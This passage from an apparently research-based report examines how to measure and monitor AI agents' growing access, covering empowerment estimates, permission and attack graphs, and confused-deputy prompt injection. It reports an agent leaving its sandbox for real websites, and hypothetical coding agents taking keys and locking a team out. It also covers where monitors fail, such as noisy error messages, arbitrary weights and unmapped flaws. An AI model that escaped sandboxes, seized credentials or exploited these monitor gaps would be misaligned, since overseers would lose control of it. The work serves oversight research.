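This maximum is called the channel capacity, a telecommunications term for the most information a line can carry per use. Here the agent's actions are the signal sent, and the later state is the signal received. For n-step empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions and S is the state after the last action.

If two of the four actions have the same result, taking all four equally often gives 1.5 bits. Producing each of the three distinct results a third of the time gives the maximum, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits, which is the agent's empowerment. If the result doesn't depend on the action, empowerment is 0. Unreliable actions give values in between. For example, if each of two actions produces its intended result 90% of the time and the other result 10%, empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

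Klyubin and colleagues decided against counting the available actions, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. Good players of the board game Othello use this kind of count when they try to keep many moves open. But a coding agent's terminal accepts a practically unlimited number of commands, and most of them produce an error. Counting the states an agent visits can also be misleading, because an agent that clicks at random may see many pages without controlling which ones it sees.

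### The running example in bits

If the outcome of interest is which resource the coding agent opens, and opening a resource always works, then empowerment is the logarithm of the number of resources the agent can reach. Like that number, empowerment depends on how many steps the calculation allows.

| Moment | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.81 |
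| Agent has the first key | 2.32 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Agent has both keys | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

With a limit of one step, the first key adds 0.74 bits and the more dangerous second key adds only 0.49. Average reachability has the same mismatch. The logarithm also shrinks the gains of agents that already have a lot of access. If an agent starts with 100 resources and takes a key to two more, it gains only 0.03 bits.

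Passwords raise a further problem because the maximum covers every action the agent could take, including typing the right password by luck. For example, an agent might have one try at a lock with a four-digit code. If the model used in the calculation includes the correct code, the agent can choose between an open lock and a closed one from the start, so its empowerment is 1 bit both before and after it learns the code. If the model instead reflects the agent's ignorance, every code has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so the choice of code makes no difference and empowerment is 0. It rises to 1 bit when the agent learns the code. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent's knowledge of its surroundings can increase its empowerment. A monitor would need a model that reflects the agent's ignorance, for the same reason that a complete model can't show growth in potential reach.

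### What counts as a different outcome

Measuring empowerment also requires a rule for when two outcomes are different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, since the page looks the same afterwards but the movement feels different. To answer such questions, they consider only what the agent itself can sense. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect of this, it adds nothing to your empowerment.

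That choice suits a theory of animal behaviour better than a safety monitor. The deletion of PocketOS's backups mattered whether or not the agent could see it. A monitor should therefore cover the state of the whole system, but that state can differ in a vast number of trivial ways.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which useless options badly distort empowerment. A person has four possible goals, and a robot chooses between two arrangements. In the first, the person can operate seven switches, but every route to the goals is blocked. In the second, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the goals. Over three steps, the person's empowerment is 9 bits in the first arrangement and 3.70 bits in the second.

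A coding agent could produce the same distortion. If a single command lets it set 20 on-or-off flags in a scratch file, it can choose among more than a million outcomes, and its empowerment is 20 bits. If the same command could also delete the production database, the number of outcomes would double and empowerment would rise by 1 bit, the same increase as from a 21st flag. The obvious remedy is to group outcomes into broad classes, such as "customer data intact" and "customer data gone", but then someone has to decide in advance which differences matter. Empowerment then loses some of its advantage over auxiliary goals.

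### Estimating empowerment from text

The standard way to calculate channel capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which keeps adjusting the probabilities of the actions until the mutual information stops rising. It requires the probability of each result after each action. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judged that it takes too much computation for a robot to run while working. The calculation is much harder for language-model agents, because their actions and observations are text. A web page rarely appears twice in exactly the same words, and a program that counts exact matches would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different states.

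*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026, presented at ICML) introduced a method called EELMA to get around this. EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) had defined as the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. It doesn't try to find the maximum because recordings of an agent show what it does, but not what would have happened if it had chosen its actions in the most informative way possible.

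The method has four steps:

1. Take recorded trajectories and draw samples from them. Each sample consists of an observation, the action the agent took next, and an observation from some randomly chosen later point, usually not much later.
2. Use a language model to turn each piece of text into an embedding, a short list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers, so that different wordings of the same state end up close together.
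3. Train two scores. One rates how well a later observation fits the current observation. The other rates how well it fits the current observation and the action together. In both cases the network has to pick the true later observation out of a batch that also contains wrong ones, a technique known as contrastive learning.
4. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the differences.

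The subtraction works because of what the scores come to represent. If o is the current observation, a the action and o* the later observation, then after training the two scores are roughly

log [P(o* | o) / P(o*)] and log [P(o* | o, a) / P(o*)]

Both scores contain P(o*), the overall frequency of the later observation, which is hard to estimate for text. Subtracting one score from the other cancels P(o*) and leaves log [P(o* | o, a) / P(o* | o)], which measures how much more likely the action made the later observation. Suppose an administrator's page makes up 1% of all later observations, 10% of those that follow a login form, and 80% of those that follow a login form when the agent enters the correct password. The scores are then log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits, and the difference is 3 bits.

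The average over all samples is the agent's effective empowerment. True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimates sometimes are, because other error terms in the two scores don't cancel completely.

Averaging over the samples for one action gives a score for that action, which is probably what a monitor would use. The score compares what follows the action with what usually follows from the same point. If an agent types the right password every time it sees the login form, typing it scores 0. If the agent got the password right nine times out of ten, and success and failure led to completely different futures, the right password would score log₂ (1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and the wrong one log₂ (1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The score measures how much an action changes the future, so an action that closes off options can score as high as one that opens them. To detect growth in an option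 set, a monitor would have to compare the empowerment of the states before and after the action.

Timing is also a problem because the calculation uses an observation from after the action. A monitor would have to either wait for the observation, losing some or all of its lead time, or predict it.

### Tests against known values and task success

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two text-based games where they could calculate the true empowerment values by counting. The games were a 5-by-5 grid with boxes in the way and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, where 1 would mean that both put the states in the same order. In the grid, empowerment was very low when boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when the agent had an open route, and highest when it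 could push the boxes.

They then had a language model reword every observation. Counting now gave typical errors of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. But in an appendix result for the puzzle, EELMA's average estimate on reworded text was only 0.025 bits, when the true average was 0.295.

Effective empowerment also depends on the agent's skill. In the grid, removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the agents could still make the same moves. A higher reading for one agent than another may therefore come from a better model or from wider access.

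The study's main purpose was to find out whether empowerment could substitute for tests of ability. It compared four models in WebArena, a set of mock websites with tasks for agents, where the reward was larger if the agent finished sooner. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no relationship, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder than getting to the right page.

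Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39, which could easily be chance with so few points. Simpler measures of variety did worse, such as how widely an agent's visits were spread over different pages (0.16). The contrast was larger in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which agents call tools. There, the correlation with reward was 0.71 for empowerment and −0.71 for the spread of visited states, which was negative because the better models made fewer different calls. That comparison uses only six points, and a crude measure, the share of an agent's states that were unique, reached 0.60.

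Myers and colleagues provide the theoretical reason to expect such correlations. They proved that, under certain assumptions, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum level of average reward. One assumption is that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. This is a reasonable starting point for measuring general ability, but safety monitoring focuses on a small number of very bad states, and an average over everything an agent might want gives little information about those.

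### The login experiment

WebArena normally logs agents in automatically. For one experiment, Song and colleagues turned this off on the mock shop's admin site. The agent had to find a page that listed usernames and passwords, then return to the login form and log in before it could start its task.

GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step logged in on 137 of 182 trajectories. Without that memory it failed on all 20 attempts, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182. The researchers averaged scores within each GPT-4o trajectory before comparing valid and invalid login details. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 (p < 0.001). For passwords alone, the averages were 0.154 and −0.112 (p < 0.001). For usernames alone, the gap was 0.204 bits but not statistically significant (p = 0.32).

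The averages over individual entries are higher, and the numbers of entries help to explain the pattern.

| What the agent typed | Valid: average bits (entries) | Invalid: average bits (entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 (458) | 0.170 (22) |
| Password | 0.210 (244) | −0.152 (265) |
| Both together | 0.365 (702) | −0.127 (287) |

Usernames make up about two thirds of the valid entries but only 8% of the invalid ones, and they score higher than passwords whether they are valid or not. The overall gap between valid and invalid entries therefore partly reflects the difference between usernames and passwords. Comparing only passwords is a fairer test, and the gap remains there.

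However, valid usernames scored twice as high as valid passwords, which is odd because a username alone doesn't grant access. An agent that found a valid username may usually have gone on to log in, so its later observations would include the administrator's pages. Whatever the reason, a monitor using this score would react more strongly to the username than to the step that grants access.

All 137 logins in the experiment were authorised expansion, because the agent needed to log in to do its task and the prompt template in the appendix gives the address of the password page. A monitor that raised an alarm at each login would have raised only false alarms. Song and colleagues nevertheless present the experiment as a way to detect an agent "accessing more resources than intended", and the lay summary on the conference's page for *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* similarly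 mentions "unexpected access or influence".

The experiment also had no harmful trajectories, so it can't show whether high scores tend to come before harm. The study reports no alarm threshold or false-positive rate. The difference between averages doesn't show how often a valid entry scores higher than an invalid one. The researchers compared login entries only with each other, so the statistics don't show how often an ordinary click scored just as high. That missing comparison matters because a website's log already records successful logins. Empowerment is attractive because, as Song and colleagues point out, it might detect important changes in access that nobody had thought to look for, but here the researchers chose the login entries first and then looked up their scores.

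In their appendix on power-seeking, the researchers are more cautious. They say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and suggest using EELMA for "preliminary screening". They also propose tracking agents during deployment, which they didn't try. EELMA would need recordings from each new environment before anyone could use it there. In the study, the estimates stabilized with about half of the recordings, and training took about four hours on one high-end graphics processor.

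### High scores without useful access

Two of the study's failures are important for monitoring. In the first, Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks in a mock version of Reddit, but its empowerment was about as high as that of better models. In 43 of 106 trajectories, it left the test environment for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. The variety of pages it saw there raised its empowerment score.

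Song and colleagues count this as a failure because the model was exercising control unrelated to its task. For monitoring, it looks more like a success, because the agent had found a network path out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). That is option-set expansion even if the agent had merely confused the copy with the real site. However, the high score was an average over all of the model's Reddit tasks, and the study doesn't report whether the score rose when the agent left.

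The other failure is harder to defend. In the retail part of τ-bench, where models passed only 3% to 7% of tasks, the smaller models had higher empowerment than the larger ones because they kept calling tools that didn't exist. Each invalid call produced a different error message, so the mutual information between actions and messages was high even though the agent had gained nothing. A struggling coding agent that guesses at commands could set off an alarm in the same way. Treating all error messages as one outcome would help, but it would also hide errors that reveal something, such as a file path or part of a key.

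### Whose options are growing

If A stands for a user's actions instead of the agent's, mutual information measures how much the user can influence what happens. Some researchers want assistants to increase that influence.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to coding assistants. They reason that a programmer typing predictable code makes no real choices, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. During training, a language model estimates the probability of each possible continuation of an existing program, and the assistant learns to produce the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. This relates to empowerment because the uncertainty about the programmer's next word sets an upper limit on how much information that word can carry about the future.

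In a study with 18 programmers solving competition-style problems, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an ordinary one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the ordinary one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study measured preferences and editing behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence that users had more influence.

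Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment would produce "a general power-seeking agent". Salge and colleagues had already noted that maximising empowerment creates a drive to avoid death, since an agent with no influence left has zero empowerment.

A monitor could track the empowerment of both the agent and the software team. When the coding agent in the running example reads the second key, its one-step empowerment rises from 2.32 to 2.81 bits, while the team's stays at 2.81. If the agent then replaces that key with one that only it knows, the team loses access to the payment service and the production database, and its empowerment drops to 2.32 bits. The monitor could then detect that the agent had gained options by taking them from the team, but only after the team had been locked out.

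The team's empowerment can also fall while its credentials stay the same. If the agent reversed every change the team made, the team's actions would no longer affect the outcome, and its empowerment would be zero even though every key still worked. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) argues that relative reachability and attainable utility can miss this loss when a state remains accessible but the person no longer controls whether it comes about.

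An agent's gain can still be harmful when the user's empowerment rises, because other people may lose empowerment. Yang and colleagues trained assistants in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and movable boxes. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of random layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal and help with it reduced the bystander's empowerment more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place.

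The researchers also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. In a company, the bystanders would include every other team that relies on the same build server, and a monitor would need to know what each team can do.

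Channel capacity may also overstate how much control people have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that this measure ignores the limits of human reasoning, whether people can attain their goals, and how to combine the empowerment of several people. A calculation based on credentials would have counted PocketOS staff as able to delete production volumes, though they didn't know they had that power.

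## Permission graphs in computer security

Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have studied how to determine who could gain which access rights. In 1976, three of them proved that no algorithm can do this for every possible system. Practical tools work because they use a simpler description of permissions, usually a permission graph, which maps identities, credentials and resources and shows who can use or take control of what. For monitoring AI agents, permission graphs have one advantage over the measures from reinforcement learning, which is that they require no training runs or auxiliary goals, only records that a company may already keep.

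### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer's permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as read, write or own. In one example, a program called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, then gives a program called Joe the right to execute Code and read Data. This adds two entries to Joe's row, which was previously empty.

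The table changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command first tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it runs a list of simple steps, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't contain it before. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak, but they stress that leaks aren't necessarily bad, because every interesting system lets somebody gain rights. They suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before asking the question. Otherwise the answer is often a trivial yes, since a file's owner could give the right away. Anyone modelling an AI agent also has to decide whether to remove administrators.

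The proof that no algorithm can predict leaks in general uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the square the machine is reading. Each command makes one move of the machine by deleting some rights and adding others, and when the machine runs past the last square, a command creates a new subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can tell whether an arbitrary access matrix will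 leak.

The question may still be answerable for a particular company. The difficulty comes from allowing both arbitrary commands and unlimited new subjects. If commands can't create anything, the table stays finite and an algorithm exists, although it may be too slow to use. An algorithm also exists if every command consists of a single step, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too limited to be interesting. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof about how hard this single-step case is.

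### Why the take-grant model is easier

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Security*, showed that the question has a fast answer in one specific system. Linear time means that the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph. In this system, the take-grant model, arrows labelled with rights connect subjects and objects. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out the only four rules that can change the rights in the graph:

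- **Take:** a subject with the take right over something can copy any right that thing holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can make something new and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights.

If a take or grant link joins two subjects and both cooperate, rights can pass between them in either direction, regardless of which way the link points. A group of subjects joined by such links is an island, and each member can get any right that another member has. Bridges, which are certain chains of take and grant links through passive objects, connect one island to another. Whether a subject could ever get a right therefore depends on whether islands and bridges connect it to something that already has that right. An algorithm can check this by searching the starting graph,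 without simulating any sequence of moves. Creating new subjects doesn't change the result, because they can't join parts of the graph that were previously unconnected.

This speed requires a crude model. In the model, a subject that can grant any right can grant every right it holds, whereas real permission systems have many conditions and exceptions. Access that the model treats as possible may therefore be possible in the real system only under certain conditions, or not at all.

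The model also distinguishes sharing a right from stealing it. A subject can steal a right if it can obtain that right without any original holder granting it. In this sense, the coding agent in the running example can steal access to the production database, because it can take both keys without anyone's help. If an administrator granted the access, that would be sharing. A monitor meant to detect what an agent could do alone needs the test for stealing, which also runs in linear time.

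Information can spread even when no rights are transferred. Bishop gives the example of a user who sees a document they have no authority to read. Similarly, if another program copies customer records into the build logs, the coding agent can read them without any link to the database. Bishop uses a separate set of rules for such cases, and a graph that records only rights will not show them.

### Attack graphs

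Attack graphs add software flaws to a permission graph. According to *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025), building one requires a list of machines and programs, a list of their flaws, and the attacker's starting position. Each flaw is listed with what an attacker needs to exploit it and what the attacker gains.

According to *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), Phillips and Swiler introduced the approach, and in 2002 Sheyner and colleagues published a way to generate the graphs automatically with model checking, a technique that explores the states a system can reach. If each point in the graph is a state of the whole network, the graph grows quickly. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions can produce more than a million states.

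MulVAL, a tool from 2005, avoids this by giving each condition its own point. Its users write facts and rules in a simple logic language called Datalog. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, give an example of a rule: a user can have a certain kind of access to a file if the user owns the file and its owner is allowed that access. Two rules would be enough for the coding agent:

1. An agent can use a resource if it can hold a credential that opens it.
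2. An agent can hold a credential if it can use a resource that contains it.

The program applies the rules to the known facts, adds each conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. With twenty conditions, it can add at most twenty conclusions. The method assumes that the agent never loses one thing by gaining another. A system that revokes the old key whenever someone requests a new one would break that assumption.

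### Identity graphs

Identity graphs map ordinary permissions and leave out software flaws. They fit AI agents well because an agent that finds a valid key doesn't need to exploit a flaw.

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, built a permission graph for an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. A link means that the first thing can control the second. There are four kinds of link. A machine controls the accounts logged in to it, an account controls the groups it belongs to, and both accounts and groups control the machines they administer. If Alice logs in to her desktop, whoever controls the desktop can act as Alice, take over the machines she administers, and then act as anyone logged in to those. The graph used logins collected over a short period, such as a week, during which the other links barely changed.

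The researchers found that someone who controlled almost any machine could go on to control many others. Their program therefore searched for small sets of links whose removal would cut off many paths, and it learned from the suggestions that administrators rejected. After an administrator had spent a few hours working with it, the number of machines from which someone could take over a large part of the organisation fell by 96%. This is strong evidence that a company can calculate potential reach at scale and then reduce it, although it comes from a single organisation. The researchers didn't analyse other organisations in detail because attackers could use the data as a map.

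BloodHound, released in 2016, applies the same idea to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing company accounts. SpecterOps, which makes BloodHound, has extended it to GitHub, the data platform Snowflake and Microsoft SQL Server, according to Security Boulevard (2025). Coding agents make these extensions more important, because a token for one of these systems often leads to a password for another. Security teams commonly ask how easily an attacker could reach a given identity, which The CyberWire's *From Access to Attack Paths* calls exposure. To monitor an agent, they would follow the links outward from the agent to see what it could reach.

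Cloud services add roles. An identity that can assume a role may temporarily act with that role's permissions, and one role may be able to assume another. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a test of AI systems on cloud security questions, therefore determines reach by following chains through a graph. The paper also notes that underestimating reach does more harm than overestimating it, because underestimates rank the most important asset too low.

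A permission graph needs a separate link for permission to change permissions, because an identity that can edit its own policy can, in effect, use anything the policy could allow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that an agent that can't delete a backup directly may still be able to do so indirectly through a service that creates credentials. It also lists credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, and services that will act for the agent among the things that determine an agent's reach.

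### The running example as a graph

We need only three kinds of link to describe the coding agent's situation. An agent *holds* a credential, a credential *opens* a resource, and a resource *contains* a credential. We assume that the configuration file is in the code repository.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | holds | team's token |
| Team's token | opens | code repository, build logs, test runner |
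| Code repository | contains | first key |
| First key | opens | storage bucket, secrets store |
| Secrets store | contains | second key |
| Second key | opens | payment service, production database |

A program computes access in hand by starting at the agent and following only "holds" and "opens" links, which gives 3 resources. It computes potential reach by also following "contains" links, which gives 7. When the agent reads the first key, the graph gains a "holds" link from the agent to that key, and access in hand rises to 5. The calculation is fast even on a large graph because the program needs to follow each link only once.

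*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in language-model agents, uses "blast radius" for the same total, meaning every resource that a subject can access in a permission graph. It also mentions counting only the resources the agent believes it has authority over, based on the text in its current context. That count would be closer to what the agent is likely to use, but it would miss a key whose power the agent hasn't yet recognised.

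The "opens" links are hard to get right, and credentials differ widely in how much access they give. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) measured what GitHub tokens that had been exposed on public websites could do. The number of repositories a token could reach ranged from none to 3,496, and one token gave administrator access to a company's entire infrastructure code and its payment services. A monitor that only counted credentials would treat all these tokens as equal.

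"Contains" links are also common, but many lead to invalid credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Only 2,117 of them were valid. If an agent's files were similar, a monitor that counted every string resembling a key as valid would be wrong about 91% of the time.

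A company can also give its agents fewer links to begin with. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing permissions from the text of each task, and argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. This would limit what the team's token can access, but it wouldn't remove a key that somebody had left in the repository.

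### Weighting resources by sensitivity

The plain count gives the build logs and the production database equal weight. Suppose the security team instead gives the code repository, build logs and test runner a weight of 1 each, the storage bucket 2, the secrets store 5, and the payment service and production database 10 each. The total is then 3 at the start, 10 after the first key and 30 after the second, instead of 3, 5 and 7. The first key adds 7 and the second adds 20, which fits the danger much better than the plain count's increase of 2 for each key.

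But the result depends mostly on the weights. In the next table, the graph stays the same and only the last four weights change. The last column is based on an alarm that goes off when a single step adds more than 10.

| Weights of bucket, store, payment service, database | Readings | Added by first key | Added by second key | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 2 | never |
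| 2, 5, 10, 10 | 3, 10, 30 | 7 | 20 | second key |
| 2, 25, 10, 10 | 3, 30, 50 | 27 | 20 | both keys |
| 10, 5, 2, 2 | 3, 18, 22 | 15 | 4 | first key |

In the third row, the team has raised the weight of the secrets store by 20 because it leads to two resources worth 10 each. This moves the alarm earlier, to the first key, much as looking more steps ahead would, but it counts those two resources twice. The last row might suit a company that keeps its customer records in the bucket. All four sets of weights are defensible for some company, but they trigger the alarm at different moments or not at all. Adding up the weights also causes a problem, because twenty harmless folders with a weight of 1 each count as much as the payment service and the production database together.

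*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses weights to limit agents instead of setting off alarms. Each resource has a weight from 0 to 1, and each agent has a budget that its actions use up. An agent can open a resource only if its weight fits within the agent's remaining budget. With the original weights divided by ten, a coding agent with 0.8 left could open the secrets store (0.5) but not the production database (1.0), even with the right key. The paper also proves that if each delegation narrows both the permissions and the budget, an agent's reach can't exceed its delegator's. These limits work only if the systems enforce them, since a database that accepts the key from anyone would let an agent in regardless of its budget.

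Agents can see such labels too. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) defines over-privileged selection as choosing a more powerful tool before ruling out weaker ones that would be sufficient. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added each tool's privilege class and cost to its description and ran 544 scenarios on eight models. This cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) similarly proposes that agents consider privilege when they plan, rather than only encountering it later as a restriction.

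### What caused the growth

The access an agent holds can grow because the agent takes a credential or creates a new link in the permission graph, or because someone else changes the settings. The total access may be the same in each case, but the causes leave different traces and require different responses.

When the coding agent reads the second key, its position in the company's permission graph changes, but the graph itself doesn't. A permission system normally has no record of this change until someone uses the key. The agent's trajectory does, because the key appears in the result of a tool call. This is an advantage of monitoring agents over employees, since nobody logs what employees read as completely.

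An agent creates a new link when it adds its account to a group, opens a network port or issues itself a token. Its potential reach then appears to grow if the old map left out its ability to make that change. A map that already treats permission to change permissions as a link would show no growth, because an agent's own actions can't expand its potential reach in a complete model. The company can usually undo this kind of change, and its audit log may record which account made it.

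An agent's access can grow without any action by the agent, for example when an administrator gives it a new role. Dunagan and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which an attacker who controls a machine waits for more users to log in. If a senior engineer logs in to a build server that the coding agent controls, the agent gains a path to everything the engineer administers. The engineer is the person to ask about this growth, and stopping the agent would not remove the exposed login.

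Correcting the map can also look like growth in the option set, as with PocketOS's domain token. A monitor should therefore keep the trajectory and recalculate earlier readings after each correction.

### Tools that are dangerous together

For AI agents, the danger often comes from a combination of abilities that are each ordinary. An agent that reads web pages may pick up hidden instructions, and if it can also read private files and send data out, those instructions could cause a leak.

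In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. They ran the tools and confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of these three abilities, of which 1,043 had exactly one and only 2 had all three. A check for all three abilities in a single tool would therefore find almost nothing, although there are about 38 million ways to choose a tool for each ability. The true numbers are probably higher, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily obtain.

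Sorting tools by ability reduces 38 million combinations, far too many to list, to one rule. *X-AgentRed* (2026) builds a more general graph, which links two tools wherever one's effect can satisfy the other's requirement. For instance, a tool that creates documents links to a tool that shares them, because sharing requires a document. There is no link from a tool that reads a document to one that changes who can see it, because reading doesn't provide permission to make that change. An AI agent decides which links exist, so the graph is easier to build but only as reliable as that agent.

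An ordinary link from A to B means A alone is enough to get B. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses links that require several things at once and proves that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together. In the example, one agent has the first ingredient, another has the second, and a forbidden ability needs both. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of this effect. MulVAL's rules can also require several conditions at once.

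Spera examined 900 recorded trajectories from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% had at least one step that needed several earlier results together. These dependencies are ordinary rather than dangerous, and Spera has a commercial interest in the method, which a provisional patent covers. Even so, the figure suggests that a map with only one-to-one links would misrepresent many agent tasks.

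Rules with several requirements also make the access matrix intractable. Bishop reports that when a system can never delete anything, the safety question is decidable if each command tests one cell, but undecidable if commands can test two. Spera's calculation stays fast because the list of possible abilities is fixed from the start.

Combinations also affect the size of a jump. Suppose the coding agent can read web pages and customer records but has no route to outside servers. If it opens one, a plain count rises by only 1, even though the agent has completed the combination. Spera states that the gain from adding abilities is submodular, meaning that an ability never adds more to a large set than to a small one. A link with two requirements appears to contradict this, since whichever requirement is met second also adds the resulting ability. A monitor could use this pattern by giving "can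 send customer data outside" its own point in the graph and a high weight, and by warning when only one requirement is missing.

### Borrowed authority

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write in a protected directory, where it stored usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. A user with no access to those records named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

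*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent with valid credentials can be tricked into misusing them. Language-model agents are vulnerable to this because they take instructions from text, and much of the text they read comes from strangers. The paper recommends that an agent delegating part of a task pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

A confused deputy attack can expand the attacker's option set without expanding the deputy's. If an outsider plants a sentence in the build logs, the coding agent still has access to the same 3 resources, but the outsider, who had no options before, can now do whatever the agent can be persuaded to do with them. A graph can represent this with links for influence as well as access, as the one in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) does. But if an agent browses the web, anyone who can publish a page then has a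 path to everything the agent can use. A cautious analysis would conclude that anyone might gain access, which is correct but not very useful.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping one graph of who delegated authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. Before a tool call, the system checks that the agent has the authority to make the call and that the content that led to the call is permitted to trigger it. The hard part is identifying that content, because a language model draws on all the text it has received.

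*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) builds a graph of actual interactions while the agents work. In its example, a user asks a messaging agent to read a new text message, which gives two points and one link. When the messaging agent then contacts an agent that manages system settings, the graph grows to three points and two links. Reading a message shouldn't normally involve the settings agent, so this growth deserves attention even though no one has gained a credential. But the system clears the graph after each round, so it would have trouble detecting an expansion spread over a long task.

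### Abilities missing from the map

Permission lists leave out much of what an agent can do. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) explains that cloud-hosted agents often inherit authority from their surroundings, including keys in environment variables, permission to run commands and access to internal services. The owner may never have decided to grant any of these.

Reading a tool's code isn't a reliable way to find out what it can do either. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), deliberately vulnerable servers scored 36.2 points higher on average when the researchers ran them in a sandbox than when they only analysed the code. The code analysis missed all seven JavaScript servers, which averaged 61.4 out of 100 when run. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite error when they flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky from the tools' descriptions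 but confirmed only 1,062 by running them.

A published tool is a fixed program that someone can test, but a coding agent writes new programs while it works. If its operator removes its email tool, the agent can write a short script that connects to a mail server, as long as it has a network route and a mail password. The tool list would no longer include email, even though the agent could still send it. It is safer to base the graph on things that the agent can't produce just by writing code, such as other people's credentials and routes through a firewall. This approach assumes that every agent with a terminal can write any program it needs, which exaggerates what weak models can do.

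Even that graph covers only recorded routes. Attack graphs include known software flaws, but a capable agent might discover a new one in the payment service and get in without a key. The agent would then hold access to 4 resources instead of 3, while the monitor would still show 3.

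## Whether agents tend to expand their options

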